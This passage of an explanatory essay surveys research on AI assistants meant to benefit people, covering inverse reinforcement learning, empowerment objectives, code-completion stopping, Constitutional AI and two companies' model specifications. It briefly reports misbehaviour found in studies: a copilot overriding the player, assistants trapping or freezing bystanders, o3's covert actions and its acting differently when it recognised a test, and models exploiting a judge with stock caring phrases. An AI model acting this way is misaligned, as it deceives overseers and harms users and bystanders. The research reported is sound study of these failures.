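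One reply is to allow for human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal their robot expected a human's demonstrations to be, and it did best with an intermediate setting. It learned nothing when it expected random behaviour, and when it expected perfection it could not distinguish between the many values of θ for which the same route was best. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games that also relaxes the assumption that the human is rational, though the robot still needs some account of how she behaves.

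Another reply is to learn that account from data. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared them with eight kinds of simulated player. Simulated players trained only to earn points finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. Those trained to imitate people predicted human actions far better but built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning did well on both prediction and speed, so the team used it to train the assistant that people later tried.

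This is a good answer for Minecraft, where the researchers told each player what to build and could see how people pursue a known goal. Nobody has similar recordings of people's lives labelled with what would be best for them.

### Empowerment

An assistant might avoid having to infer people's goals by making them better able to do whatever they want. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this ability, called empowerment. They defined it as a channel capacity, which in communication theory is the most information that a channel, such as a telephone line, can carry. Here the person's actions are the message, and the later state of the world is what comes out at the other end:

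empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A.

A is a sequence of actions and S is the state that follows. Their mutual information, I(A; S), is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about S.

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. If the robot opens B and C, she can reach two places, so her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Opening A and D as well doesn't increase it. If a lottery sent her to one of a hundred rooms regardless of what she did, her empowerment would be zero.

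Du and colleagues add a multiple of the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward. They compared this method with goal inference on a small grid, where four blocks trapped a simulated person and only the assistant could move the blocks. When the assistant had two candidate goals, one of them correct, goal inference always succeeded and averaged 2.6 steps. When the true goal was missing from the list, goal inference succeeded in 55% of trials. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the true goal, and the person waited beside it without giving further clues. The empowerment method always succeeded but averaged 4.8 steps.

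The researchers also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a copilot that could not see the landing site. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so the copilot's bonus used a proxy, the spread of the craft's final positions after ten random sequences of actions. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. The bonus had taught the copilot to steady the craft. But if the researchers gave it too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing, though it was the player's aim, would end her control over where the craft went.

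Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace the maximum with the influence that a person has when she acts as she normally does. They call this effective empowerment:

effective empowerment = expected value of Σ γ^t × I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t).

Here a_t is her action at step t, s_t is the current state, s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, and γ discounts the future. A neural network estimates the mutual information by learning which actions tend to precede which states. In a cramped kitchen in the game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with an assistant trained on this measure, 69 with a partner that acted at random and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's reward. Myers and colleagues did not test the method on real people.

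They also prove a connection between effective empowerment and reward. Suppose the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, can eventually reach any state, and has goals that are spread evenly over all states. Then, for a long enough horizon,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward.

Raising her empowerment therefore raises the minimum reward she can expect. She may still get no more than before, because her reward may already have been well above that minimum. Real goals are also not evenly spread, since most possible arrangements of a person's belongings are of no use to that person.

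The measure also gives a low value to settled habits. If a man always takes the same road to work, an observer learns nothing new from his choice, so the choice adds nothing to his effective empowerment, however much he likes that road.

### Code assistants that know when to stop

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that complete a programmer's code. Typing something predictable carries little information, so the team trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

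One method trains a coding assistant without ratings from anyone. It cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely each following piece of text is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next four pieces have probabilities of 99%, 97%, 95% and 50%. The first three together have a probability of 91%, and adding the fourth would lower it to 46%, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop.

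When the assistant was a small Llama model helping a simulated programmer, the method more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative. Eighteen people then tried this trained assistant and an untrained version that wrote at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Fourteen said they would enjoy the trained one more. People accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the untrained version's, which Ellis and colleagues report as a 31% increase. But the trained assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so people accepted about 17 from it and 21 from the untrained version.

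The study suggests that programmers prefer an assistant that interrupts them less and leaves them less to delete. Preference and acceptance rates do not show whether the assistant gave them more control over the result. The method rewards predictability as a proxy for empowerment. For competition problems, the only kind tested, a predictable line is probably safe to fill in. In ordinary software, a predictable line could contain an important decision, such as how to store customers' data, and the most common choice may be wrong for a particular company.

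### Unwanted options and other people's options

Empowerment measures how many options a person has, regardless of their value. Going from 1 reachable state to 2 adds one bit, and so does going from 8 to 16. A ramp that lets a wheelchair user leave her house therefore adds no more empowerment than offering eight more televisions to a shopper who already has eight to choose from.

Some good choices also reduce a person's options. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a child has fewer holiday options, yet nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. The smoker may ask his assistant to block cigarette orders because he wants to lose that option. An assistant that only maximised his empowerment would refuse.

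A defender could reply that empowerment is most useful when an assistant does not know what someone wants. Du and colleagues accept that inferring goals works better when the possible goals are few and known, and suggest combining the two methods. The assistant could then follow the smoker's request and use empowerment only when his wishes were unclear. But the assistant would again need a model of what he wants, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

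Empowering one person can disempower another. For example, an assistant that keeps a manager's calendar flexible might reserve scarce meeting rooms that colleagues need. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this on a five-by-five grid. A simulated user and a bystander each walked towards goals while an assistant, trained to help only the user, moved boxes. The bystander counted as disempowered if its effective empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 layouts for each type of assistant.

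| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout the assistant stood on the bystander's goal, and in another it left her trapped in a corner because freeing her would not have helped the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated her movements as interference. The empowerment assistant assumed she would move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

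These percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence, but not how much they lost. They also depend on the choice of baseline. A bystander trapped from the start counts as disempowered if random moves would have freed her, even though the trained assistant did not trap her.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. They tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new reward increased her empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. Adding two people's empowerment requires someone to choose weights, just as adding their benefits does.

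### Training against a written text

A developer can instead describe good behaviour in words. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a principle from a written list, and rewrites it. The developers train the model to produce the rewritten answers. The model then writes pairs of answers, and a language model chooses the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. The developers train a reward model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. In the original experiments, the written principles replaced human judgements of harmlessness, but people still rated helpfulness.

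Training against written principles still produces a score, but the developer writes down reasons and standards, and a model uses them to score each case. Laukkonen and colleagues see this as a possible way to train for flourishing, because a principle can describe a virtue as well as a prohibition. They think current versions lean towards safety, which allows harmless replies that do little good.

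A principle can also be very general. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a single principle, to do what is best for humanity. The largest models learned from it to avoid behaviour it did not mention, such as expressing a desire for power. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular harms.

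### Two companies' accounts of helping people

In January 2026, Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models that relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. In it, the company asks Claude to consider a user's long-term well-being as well as her request. Anthropic writes that technology designed for engagement can serve people's short-term interests but harm them in the long term, and that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. The company accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in programming, but someone who has said she wants to improve might. Anthropic also considers moralising and paternalism disrespectful.

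This is close to the theory that benefit depends on informed preferences. It leaves Claude to judge whether the smoker, on reflection, would endorse his request for help quitting or his request to order cigarettes.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, gives more weight to instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then the user's. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI told its models to consider the goal of benefiting humanity when interpreting the rules, but not to act directly to benefit humanity unless instructed to. It also tells its models not to be sycophantic. In October 2025, it added guidance on supporting users' relationships with other people and avoiding language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

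The two texts agree on many ordinary cases, since both companies want their models to respect users' choices and avoid flattery. They differ on where the main risk lies. A model may become paternalistic if it relies more on its own view of a user's interests, but relying more on the user's instructions may lead it to serve a wish the user later regrets.

### Whether the texts change behaviour

There is good evidence that training models to follow a text can change what they do. Bai and colleagues found that people judged their models less harmful than similarly helpful models trained with ordinary RLHF. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a short text that prohibited covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. Across a range of tests, the rate of covert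 actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of the fall may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested, since the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert actions.

These experiments measured harmful and covert behaviour, which is easier to recognise than lasting benefit. Neither followed up with users to see whether they were better off.

The judge that reads the text is itself a proxy, and a model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Bai and colleagues found that models trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases telling users that they were valid, valued and cared for. The judge had apparently rewarded caring language, which a model can easily produce. A principle about long-term interests can fail in the same way, because a reply can mention a user's goals and suggest that she see her friends without being good advice for her.

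Developers can rewrite a principle once they notice such a habit, which is easier than retraining thousands of raters. They can also have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. For everyday advice, however, those people may disagree about the right verdict, as the clinicians and counsellors in Luettgau and colleagues' trial often did.
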